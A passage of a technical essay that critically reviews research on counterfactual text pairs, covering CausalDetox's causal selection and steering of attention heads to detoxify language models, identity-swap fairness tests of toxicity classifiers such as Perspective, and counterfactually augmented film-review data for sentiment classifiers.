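The perfect success rate for non-toxic versions is more worrying than the refusals. The workers who wrote ParaDetox produced acceptable rewrites for only 60% of their sentences, and the hateful claims in Implicit Hate should be even harder to rewrite. If Vicuna-13B produced a paraphrase that was counted as valid for every sentence, it must sometimes have replaced the claim with a milder one.

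The filter would not catch this, because it removes paraphrases unrelated to the seed, and a softened claim about the same group is still related. Wang and colleagues call their filtering strict, but they don't report how similar in meaning the two halves of a pair are, or how often the toxic half is actually toxic. They acknowledge that the data depend on the abilities and biases of Vicuna-13B, that the pairs may lack the variety of human rewrites, and that any bias could carry over into their evaluation and their method.

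### Necessary and sufficient causes

To choose which parts of a language model to change in CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues use three quantities from causal theory, as formulated by Wang and Jordan (2021) in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (a different Wang). Let Z be 1 if a text has some feature and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the text gets a certain label. Y(Z = 0) is the label the text would have had without the feature.

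- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with both the feature and the label would have lost the label without the feature: P(Y(Z = 0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1).
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither would have gained the label by gaining the feature: P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0).
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the label follows the feature both ways: P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 and Y(Z = 0) = 0).

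Wang and Jordan illustrate these with photographs that people label as showing a dog or not. Adding a dog's face to a picture is sufficient for the "dog" label, but adding grass is not, even if dogs and grass often appear together. The combined feature "a dog's face and four legs" is sufficient but not necessary, because a picture of a dog with three visible legs still shows a dog.

All three are counterfactual quantities, so even a perfect experiment may not determine them. Suppose a website inserts an insult into randomly chosen comments, and its moderation model hides 70% of the comments with the insult and 20% of those without. The table shows two populations of comments that would both produce this result.

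| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden only with the insult | 50% | 70% |
| Hidden either way | 20% | 0% |
| Hidden neither way | 30% | 10% |
| Hidden only without the insult | 0% | 20% |
| **Total hidden with the insult** | 70% | 70% |
| **Total hidden without the insult** | 20% | 20% |
| PN | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.70 = 1 |
| PS | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.88 |
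| PNS | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The PNS is the share of comments in the first row. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls a member of this group a "Responder". Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the experiment limits the PNS to a range. It is at least the difference between the two rates, 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and at most the smaller of 0.70 and 1 − 0.20, which is 0.70. If an insult never causes the model to show a comment it would otherwise have hidden, the fourth row is empty and the PNS is exactly 0.50.

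With a moderation model, a more direct way is to run it on both versions of each comment and count the outcomes. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) does something similar for hate speech classifiers. It estimates how necessary a word is by altering sets of words that include it and averaging the change in the classifier's prediction. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the lower bound from labelled texts, without altering them.

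### Choosing attention heads

The features in CausalDetox are the outputs of attention heads. A modern language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from the words so far. Each head adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal representation of the text. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

Wang and colleagues build on a method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) for making language models more truthful. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe, a linear classifier, on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model wrote. A possible weakness is that a head's output may predict toxicity or truth without affecting what the model writes.

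CausalDetox replaces probe accuracy with an estimate of the PNS, in four steps.

1. Run labelled toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and record the output of every head.
2. Summarise the context of each text, such as its topic and style, in 32 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, extracts these from the activations.
3. For each head, fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from the head's output and the context.
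4. Score the head with the formula below, and keep the heads with the highest scores.

Score = (1 / 2σ²) × Σ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ)

Here aᵢ is how far the head's output moves the predicted label of text i from the average, bᵢ is how far the context moves it, and σ² is the variance of the prediction errors. Because a² + 2ab equals (a + b)² − b², the score measures how much more the predictions vary when the head's contribution is added to the context's. Wang and Jordan derive the formula as an approximation to the logarithm of the lower bound, up to a constant. Scoring every head takes about 6 seconds, compared with 27 for training all the probes.

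The formula handles each text separately, using its label, the head's output and the context. It doesn't use how toxic and non-toxic texts are paired, so any collection of labelled texts would work. Pairs could still help, because if every seed appears in both a toxic and a non-toxic version, its topic cannot predict the label.

The formula may not handle confounding well. Suppose a head's contribution a is +0.3 for half the texts and −0.3 for the rest. If the context's contribution b is always zero, the average of a² + 2ab is 0.09. If b is +0.2 for the first half and −0.2 for the second, the average is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21. The score more than doubles, although the head contributes no more than before, because its output varies along with topic and style. Wang and Jordan add a penalty for features that the context predicts well when they train representations with their bound, but the ranking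 in CausalDetox has no such penalty.

Another problem is that the label in CausalDetox describes the text that the language model reads. Wang and Jordan assume that annotators label what they see in an image or a text, so its features cause the label. Changing a head's output would not change the label, since the annotators never saw the head. In Wang and Jordan's framework, setting the feature to a different value means editing the text until the head responds differently. A high score is thus evidence that a head detects something that makes texts toxic, but it does not show that the head helps the model write toxic text.

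Wang and colleagues say they do not claim to have fully identified the model's causal structure. They list their reliance on the autoencoder as a limitation, since it may miss some of the confounding. As evidence that the chosen heads matter, they cite experiments that change the heads directly.

### Steering with a difference between averages

Once they have chosen the heads, Wang and colleagues compute a steering vector for each one, a direction that they add to the head's output to shift the model's behaviour. It is the average difference between the head's outputs for the two halves of a pair:

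v = average of [output for the non-toxic version − output for the toxic version]

The method adds α × σ × v to the head's output at every token the model writes. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction v, and α sets the strength of the change.

The steering vector does not depend on which toxic text is paired with which non-toxic one, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 3 and 5 for two toxic texts and 1 and 2 for their non-toxic versions. The differences are 1 − 3 = −2 and 2 − 5 = −3, with an average of −2.5. If we swap the non-toxic versions, the differences are 2 − 3 = −1 and 1 − 5 = −4, and the average is still −2.5.

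Li and colleagues already computed their vectors this way from answers labelled true or false, without needing to match them one to one. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, the difference between averages raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the direction the probe learned raised it to only 34.8%.

Pairs are still useful because they balance the two groups. If toxic comments are more often about politics, a vector computed from unpaired comments would point away from politics as well as toxicity, and the steered model might avoid political subjects. When every comment has both a toxic and a non-toxic version, the share of political comments is the same in both groups, so politics cancels out. Anything the rewriter changes along with toxicity does not cancel, so if the non-toxic versions are all polite, the vector also points towards politeness.

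Wang and colleagues also propose local steering, which computes a separate vector for each input because insults aimed at different groups, or written in different styles, may need different corrections. The method finds the pairs whose activations are most similar to the input's, averages the differences within those pairs, giving the closest pairs more weight, and mixes the result with the vector for the whole data set.

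### How much the causal criterion helps

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of pairs: the ToxiGen and Implicit Hate parts of ParaTox, and ParaDetox. They used half of the pairs to choose heads and compute vectors and the other half for evaluation, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The models continued sentences, and Detoxify, a publicly available classifier, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for two of the models.

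| Model and data | No steering | Heads chosen by probe accuracy | Heads chosen by the causal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ToxiGen | 0.2499 | 0.2081 | 0.1829 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Implicit Hate | 0.2985 | 0.2360 | 0.2142 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ParaDetox | 0.4751 | 0.3785 | 0.3640 |
| Qwen-7B, ToxiGen | 0.2555 | 0.1731 | 0.1524 |
| Qwen-7B, Implicit Hate | 0.2833 | 0.1671 | 0.1446 |
| Qwen-7B, ParaDetox | 0.4559 | 0.4345 | 0.3811 |

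The causal criterion gave the lowest toxicity in all 12 combinations of model and data. On average, steering the heads with the most accurate probes lowered the score by 0.047, and switching to the causal criterion lowered it by a further 0.025.

The paper's abstract reports up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction. This figure is the largest of the 12 gaps, 0.4345 − 0.3811 = 0.0534, and comes from Qwen-7B on the human-written pairs in ParaDetox, not from ParaTox. It is a difference of 5.34 points on a 100-point scale, or 12% of 0.4345.

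Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation in the results. For LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox, the two criteria differ by 0.0145, while the reported margins are 0.0529 and 0.0301. All 12 gaps point the same way, which is more persuasive than any single gap. But the choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of criterion. When Wang and colleagues steered 10 heads of Mistral-7B instead of 5, at the same strength, its toxicity on ParaDetox rose from 0.2477 to 0.3058, a bigger change than any of the 12 gaps.

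Stronger steering can also lower the score by ruining the text. With LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox and a strength of 5, the score falls from 0.3858 with 18 heads to 0.3644 with 36 and 0.3230 with 72. Doubling the strength with 72 heads lowers it to 0.0109, but GPT-4o-mini then rates the fluency of the output at 0.45 out of 2, where 0 means gibberish. The damage is much smaller at the settings used for the main results, where fluency falls in 7 of the 12 combinations, rises in 3 and stays the same in 2.

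Wang and colleagues computed steering vectors from the machine-written pairs in the ToxiGen part of ParaTox and used them on ParaDetox. LLaMA-3-8B had a toxicity score of 0.3634, about the same as the 0.3640 it had with vectors from the human-written pairs. Mistral-7B did worse with the machine-written pairs, scoring 0.2804 compared with 0.2477 for the human-written ones (lower is better). Machine-written pairs can thus sometimes produce a steering vector as good as one from human-written pairs, at least as judged by a toxicity classifier. The pairs may still not be accurate counterfactuals, because a vector that also points towards politeness might lower the score just as well.

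Wang and colleagues also used the PNS score to retrain the selected heads of LLaMA-3-8B. Retraining 18 heads reduced its toxicity on ToxiGen from 0.2499 to 0.2200 without steering. Retraining and steering 36 heads reduced it to 0.1689. But steering had little effect on Vicuna-13B, the model that wrote the pairs. Its score was 0.2127 without steering and between 0.2038 and 0.2151 at the four settings they tried.

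### Switching heads off

Disabling the chosen heads tests more directly whether they contribute to toxic output. Wang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen, without steering, starting with the highest-ranked heads.

| Heads disabled | Toxicity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 0.2499 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 0.2443 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 0.2577 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 0.2372 |
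| 36 | 0.2088 | 0.2392 |

Toxicity falls steadily as more heads are disabled using the causal ranking, but fluctuates and ends only slightly lower using the probe ranking. Disabling 36 heads also harms the text less with the causal ranking. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rises from 13.01 to 16.09, compared with 30.53 for the probe ranking.

This is the best evidence that the causal criterion finds heads that affect what the model writes, and it does not depend on the assumptions behind the formula. A related experiment with local steering of 36 heads supports the same conclusion: toxicity was 0.2446 for heads chosen at random, 0.2041 for those chosen by probe accuracy and 0.1728 for those chosen by the causal criterion.

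But Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the heads necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Disabling 36 of them lowers the toxicity score by 16%, so most of the toxic output does not depend on them. There is also no matching test of sufficiency, such as pushing the same heads in the toxic direction and checking whether a civil continuation turns toxic.

### Human ratings and side effects

Because Detoxify can miss subtle toxicity, Wang and colleagues also rated some of LLaMA-3-8B's output themselves. Two of them judged continuations of 60 prompts, 20 from each data set, without knowing which method had produced each continuation.

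| Method | Average toxicity rating (0 or 1) | Average fluency rating (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.240 | 1.89 |
| Heads chosen by probe accuracy | 0.203 | 1.75 |
| Heads chosen by the causal criterion | 0.184 | 1.79 |

The raters' averages put the methods in the same order as the automatic scores, but the sample is too small to show which way of choosing heads is better. Two raters and 60 prompts give 120 ratings per method, so the averages correspond to about 29, 24 and 22 "toxic" ratings. The causal criterion is ahead by about two ratings, and the raters disagreed on 13% of the outputs.

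Steering also made the models worse at arithmetic. Wang and colleagues measured this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives the models' accuracy when steered with the same number of heads and the same strength as in the main experiments.

| Model | No steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 59.7% |
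| Vicuna-7B | 46.0% | 40.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads are specific to toxicity and largely separate from the reasoning heads. A loss of 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points seems rather large if that is true. The heads may have other functions, or the vectors may contain more than toxicity, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not include heads chosen by probe accuracy, so we do not know whether the causal criterion reduces the side effects.

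The sample outputs suggest that steering changes opinions as well as tone. One prompt begins with a sexist claim about marriage. The unsteered model defends the claim, while the steered model calls it outdated and recommends mutual respect. Most people would prefer the steered reply in a chatbot, but it is not a proper counterfactual because it expresses the opposite view, and ParaTox pairs are defined to differ only in toxicity.

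All of these experiments used English text. Wang and colleagues note that standards of toxicity vary between cultures, so the same heads and strengths may not work in other languages.

### Does it matter which texts are paired?

To test whether the pairing itself matters, Wang and colleagues applied local steering to LLaMA-3-8B, using the 256 pairs most similar to each input. In the control condition, they first shuffled "the non-toxic side of the retrieved neighbors", so most toxic texts were matched with the non-toxic version of a different seed.

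| Condition | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.2499 | 13.01 |
| Local steering, pairs intact | 0.1728 | 14.76 |
| Local steering, pairs shuffled | 0.2482 | 16.38 |

Shuffling removed almost all of the benefit, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the alignment between the two halves of each pair. But their printed formula for the shuffled condition is a plain average of the 256 differences, which shuffling cannot change, as the example with two pairs showed. If the experiment followed that formula, the vector would be the same as a plain average over the intact pairs, and shuffling could not have caused any of the loss.

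The weights are one possible explanation. Ordinary local steering gives more weight to the closest neighbours, so shuffling changes the result, because each non-toxic text takes on the weight of another pair. In the earlier example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−3) = −2.1 for the intact pairs and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−4) = −1.3 for the shuffled ones. If the weights are nearly equal, the change is close to zero. Wang and colleagues do not give the value of the parameter that determines how unequal the weights are.

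Alternatively, the code may have drawn the non-toxic texts from the whole data set. The toxic texts would then resemble the input while the non-toxic ones covered every topic, so the vector would include the difference in topic, a good example of confounding. It would still be surprising for the benefit to vanish, because a single vector for the whole data set, which also averages over every topic, reduces toxicity to 0.1829. A programming error is also possible.

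Until someone checks the code or repeats the experiment, the result is poor evidence that one-to-one pairing matters. Even if the weights explain it, the finding would apply only to local steering. Shuffling all the pairs in the data would not change the ranking of heads or the ordinary steering vectors, which together produced the main results.

The paraphrases might contribute to those results by balancing the toxic and non-toxic groups, and this would be quite easy to measure. The seeds already have toxicity labels, so a researcher could compute steering vectors from the original, unmatched toxic and non-toxic seeds and compare them with the vectors from ParaTox. If the two worked equally well, the roughly 20,000 generated pairs would have added little. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

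## Changing the group mentioned to test a toxicity classifier

The paired texts in ParaDetox and ParaTox differ in toxicity and are meant to match in everything else. A researcher can also hold toxicity fixed and vary another attribute, such as the social group that a comment mentions. If a toxicity classifier scores the two versions differently, the change of group affected the score. Researchers began to use this test after early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

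Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced these scores to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At these rates, about 500 of every 100,000 comments would contain the word, and about 288 of those 500 would be toxic (3% of the 9,600 toxic comments). That is 58%, six times the overall rate. A classifier can therefore lower its training error by treating the word as a sign of abuse, even though the abuse usually lies in the rest of the comment. The same confounding distorts a comparison of toxic with non-toxic comments, but here the classifier learns it.

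Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding 4,620 harmless passages that contained such words. Jigsaw used the same technique in its Perspective API, a free online service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), the later version was less biased, but some bias remained.

### Templates and word swaps

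The easiest way to vary the group is to write a sentence with a gap for the group's name. Dixon and colleagues put the names of many groups into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Templates let the researcher fully control the rest of the sentence, but the resulting sentences do not look much like real comments.

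Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, also swapped group words in real comments. They measured the average absolute difference between a text's score and the scores of its swapped versions. The table shows their results for one simple sentence and three classifiers. They trained the first classifier normally. For the second, they replaced group words with a single placeholder. For the third, they added a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped version received different scores.

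| Sentence | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Penalty for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With ordinary training, the score for the "gay" sentence differs from the other four by 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, an average of 0.78. The placeholder replaced "gay" and "straight" but not "Christian". It gives the "gay" and "straight" sentences the same score, but that score is 0.61 even though both are harmless, so equal scores can still be wrong.

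Word swaps in real comments often go wrong because they ignore the rest of the sentence. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used a word list that replaces "lesbian" with "straight", which would turn "She is a lesbian" into "She is a straight". The list also replaces "Muslims" with "Christians" and "mosque" with "church", but has no entry for "Ramadan". "Muslims pray at the mosque during Ramadan" would become "Christians pray at the church during Ramadan", which is grammatical but false. If a classifier gave that sentence an unexpected score, we could not tell whether it was responding to the change of group or to the odd pairing of Christians with Ramadan.

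Swapping the group mentioned in a comment may not change its topic, even if the result is fluent and sensible. People usually call cisgender athletes just "athletes", so a comment changed from "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" is almost certainly still about transgender people.

### Four ways to take Islam out of a comment

Fryer and colleagues compared four ways of removing references to Islam from comments. They took 200 comments that mentioned Islam from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million internet comments from 2015 to 2017. They chose only comments that at most 10% of annotators had called toxic.

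- Substitution: they replaced each word on a list with a Christian counterpart, such as "Bible" for "Quran".
- Deletion: they removed the listed words.
- Language model: they told LaMDA, a Google model, to "make this not about Muslims". It wrote up to 16 versions, and an automatic filter chose one that was similar to the original and seemed not to mention Islam.
- Polyjuice: they used an older model that makes many kinds of edits, with the same filter.

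Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. They called a rewrite good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label as the original, and scored at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning. They then ran the good pairs through Perspective.

| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good overall | Mean change in Perspective score |
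|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | −0.15 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | too few good pairs |

Deletion often ruined the sentence. One commenter complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and deletion left three empty pairs of quotation marks. The language model's rewrites were fluent, but more than a quarter of them still contained some reference to Islam.

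The average score fell with all three methods that produced enough good pairs, so Perspective rated harmless comments as more toxic when they mentioned Islam. But the effect was twice as large with deletion as with substitution.

### Why the methods disagree

One reason is that substitution compares Islam with Christianity, while deletion compares Islam with no religion. Suppose a classifier adds 0.09 to the score of any comment that mentions a religion and a further 0.08 if the religion is Islam. Deletion then lowers the score by 0.17 and substitution by only 0.08, because the Christian version still mentions a religion. A language model that removed religion from 78% of the comments and swapped in Christianity in the rest would lower the average score by 0.15. I chose these numbers to match the results, so they are not evidence that Perspective works this way. However, Fryer and colleagues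 similarly conjecture that it may treat all references to religion as somewhat toxic.

The methods also succeeded on different comments. Substitution gave 169 good pairs, the language model 119 and deletion 66. Deletion works best when the group word is an adjective the sentence doesn't need, as in "the Muslim woman", and these comments may differ from the rest in how strongly Perspective reacts to them. Averaging over only the comments that all three methods handled well, probably about 50, would remove this problem, but Fryer and colleagues do not report that average.

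Finally, some rewrites changed more than the group. Over a third of the language model's good rewrites had a similarity rating of only about 2, which allows changes beyond those needed to remove references to Islam. In one example, the model replaced "Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" with "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court", which changes the comment's topic from foreign influence to American politics. It would help to know how much the classifier's score changes when someone rewords a comment without changing the group. Other researchers have made this comparison for gender swaps in medical questions.

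The three numbers measure different effects of mentioning Islam, and none is the single true effect. Substitution is the relevant result for a website that wants to treat Muslims and Christians alike, and deletion is the relevant result for one that worries about discouraging any discussion of Islam. Substitution does not always give the smallest effect. In a smaller test on comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, the average change was −0.28 for substitution and −0.25 for the language model, though the substitution figure comes from only 10 pairs.

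### When equal scores would be wrong

All of these tests assume that the two versions deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a pair that deserves different scores, because only the first is a common insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. If human raters would give the two sentences 0.7 and 0.1, an accurate classifier should show a gap of 0.6, and a classifier that gives both the same score must be wrong about at least one of them.

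More careful rewriting cannot solve this problem, because the sentence is hurtful only through the combination of the group word and the other words. Changing the group therefore changes the toxicity, which the test is supposed to hold fixed. The same is true of remarks that rely on a stereotype about one group.

Forcing equal scores can therefore make a classifier miss real abuse. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments with group words that the ordinary classifier caught but the one with the penalty missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The classifier with the penalty caught 20 other toxic comments that the ordinary one missed, and none of those had asymmetric counterfactuals.

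Garg and colleagues suggest testing mainly on harmless comments, as Fryer and colleagues later did, because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless. Changing "black power" to "white power" is an exception. The restriction works less well in training, where the penalty also affects toxic comments. When Garg and colleagues applied it only to harmless comments, the average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent the different group words in nearly the same way.

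A language model can also filter the pairs. A stereotype is usually much more probable with one group's name in it than with another's, so *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) compares the probabilities of the two versions and discards pairs in which they differ too much. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found that filtering out unlikely counterfactuals improved both fairness under swaps and accuracy. The filter should also catch some swaps that produce implausible sentences, such as Christians observing Ramadan. But it works only if the language model has learned the stereotypes, and a sentence's probability is only a rough guide to whether it would hurt anyone.

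### Newer tests, and the end of Perspective

Later classifiers still show this bias. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran swap tests in 2024 on five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. They used 34 pairs of neutral words in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Texts with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than their counterparts. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. The gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because the rest of the sentence had already brought the score near its maximum.

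Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw would handle access requests only until February. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Repeating the 2022 experiment exactly was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number rated toxic by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but the archive is of limited use for counterfactual tests, which need scores for newly written texts.

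Researchers increasingly use general language models for this work instead. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. They filled 421 templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detectors, with the names of seven groups in turn. For every template, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six.

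All four models were more than 95% accurate overall, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, Hy4 by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek by 4.4. The early classifiers made the opposite error, flagging too much harmless text as abusive. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

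Without pairs, the comparison can exaggerate differences between groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess error for Black people was only 3.6 points. Much of the raw difference came from slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

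Wang and Song treat the gap for women as a failure of the models, but some of it may arise because changing the group also changes how much hostility a sentence implies. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. "Woman" is an everyday word for an individual, while a speaker who says "trans people" has chosen to mention the group, so the sentence about trans people is arguably better evidence of hostility to the group. This doesn't explain why Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening."

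## Film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

Pairs can also help train a classifier. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, then trained sentiment classifiers on both versions. Researchers call such training sets counterfactually augmented data.

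The edits were meant to stop classifiers from relying on features that correlate with the label but don't determine it. In the original IMDb reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Suppose 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative. If editors reverse the sentiment of all 100 and leave the genre unchanged, the combined 200 reviews are half negative and half positive, so "horror" no longer predicts the label. The same is true of every other feature the editors leave unchanged.

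### How the workers edited the reviews

Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it.

The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each review. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. They found eight common kinds of edit.

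| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep view | a "deep" view |
| Inserting a modifier | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
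| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

Only 60 of the 2,500 reviews (2.4%) had no acceptable revision, compared with 40% of the sentences in ParaDetox. One likely reason is that these workers could change what the text claims. The two reviews in a pair describe the same film but express opposite opinions, so they are not paraphrases.

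### Two editors rarely make the same changes

Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap between two editors' revisions of the same review by dividing the number of positions that both had changed by the number that either had changed. If each editor changes 10 words and 4 of those words are changed by both, the overlap is 4 / 16 = 25%. The average overlap was 25.5%, ranging from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for those of more than 300.

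The measure is rough because it counts where the editors made changes and ignores what they wrote. But an overlap this low suggests that a review has many minimal edits, even though "change nothing unnecessarily" seems to allow only one. Suppose a classifier's score falls by 0.6 when one editor replaces the adjectives and by 0.3 when another hints at sarcasm. Both numbers estimate the effect of sentiment on the same review, and we can't tell from the original which revision the reviewer would have written.

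### Training on both versions

The table shows the accuracy of two of the classifiers, a Bi-LSTM and BERT. A Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads text in both directions. BERT is a larger network that had already been trained on a lot of other text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
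| 1,707 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. Training on both sets raised its accuracy to 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.5% on original ones (the paper's introduction gives 81.7%). Doubling the number of original reviews had a much smaller effect, so most of the gain came from the edits rather than the extra data. BERT trained only on original reviews lost only 5.2 percentage points on revised ones.

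The 92.0% probably overstates the improvement, because the edited reviews seem easier to classify. A Bi-LSTM trained and tested on edited reviews reached 89.1%, compared with 79.3% for one trained and tested on the same number of originals. Editors may express sentiment more plainly than reviewers do, or in more predictable ways, such as putting quotation marks around praise. BERT could also tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

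Tests on unedited text are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues ran five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Training on both original and edited film reviews beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%. But on unedited film reviews, BERT was slightly more accurate when trained only on original reviews (90.2% against 88.5%), perhaps because genre helps predict sentiment in them.

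### Why editing should help

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers two causal accounts of the editing. In the first, the words of a review cause its label, as when an annotator reads it, and the editor intervenes on those words. In the second, the writer's opinion causes the words, and the editor simulates the review the writer would have produced with the opposite opinion. The second is close to the definition of a counterfactual text.

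A linear model can explain why a classifier relies on genre at all. Suppose that sentiment words and genre share a hidden cause, that only the sentiment words affect the label, and that every coefficient and noise variance is 1. If the sentiment words are measured exactly, a regression gives them a weight of 1 and genre a weight of 0. If they are measured with an error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because genre helps to recover information lost to the error. A small network trained on few reviews also measures sentiment imperfectly. Editing breaks the link between sentiment and genre, so the weight on genre falls to zero however large the error is.

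To test this account, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. These results fit the view that the edited words express sentiment in any kind of review, while the others include clues that work only for films. The pattern was weaker for BERT, which lost 13.6 points on Yelp when random words replaced the unedited ones.

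### When editors change only some of the relevant features

Joshi and He argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) that edited pairs can also teach a classifier to ignore relevant features. Their main example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected edited pairs for this task too.

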